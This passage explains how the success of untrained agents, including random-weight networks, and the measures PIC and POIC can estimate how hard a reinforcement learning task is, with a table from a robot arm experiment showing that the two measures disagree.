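The choice of untrained agent matters too. An agent that picks every action at random tends to wander back and forth. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) instead tests many neural networks with random weights. Each network responds consistently to what it observes, so some may cross a room that an agent acting at random almost never would. The best agent for predicting early learning is one that behaves as the training algorithm will in its first episodes.

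More elaborate scores can be misleading. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) proposes a measure, PIC, of how much an agent's return depends on which random network controls it. A related measure, POIC, concerns success instead of the return itself. In both cases, a higher value is supposed to mean an easier task. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) applied them to a simulated two-jointed robot arm with frequent rewards:

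| Task | PIC | POIC |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 4.200 | 0.0007 |
| Obstacle | 3.671 | 0.0213 |

The obstacle made the task harder according to PIC but much easier according to POIC, so a plain success rate is easier to interpret than either measure.

How often an untrained agent succeeds shows where it is likely to find its first rewards, but not what it will learn from them. A short training run at each density, followed by tests at the others, can show what it learns. Counting early successes would have correctly shown that 24 boxes was the easier start for the dog, but not that the dog would run in circles when only one box was left.
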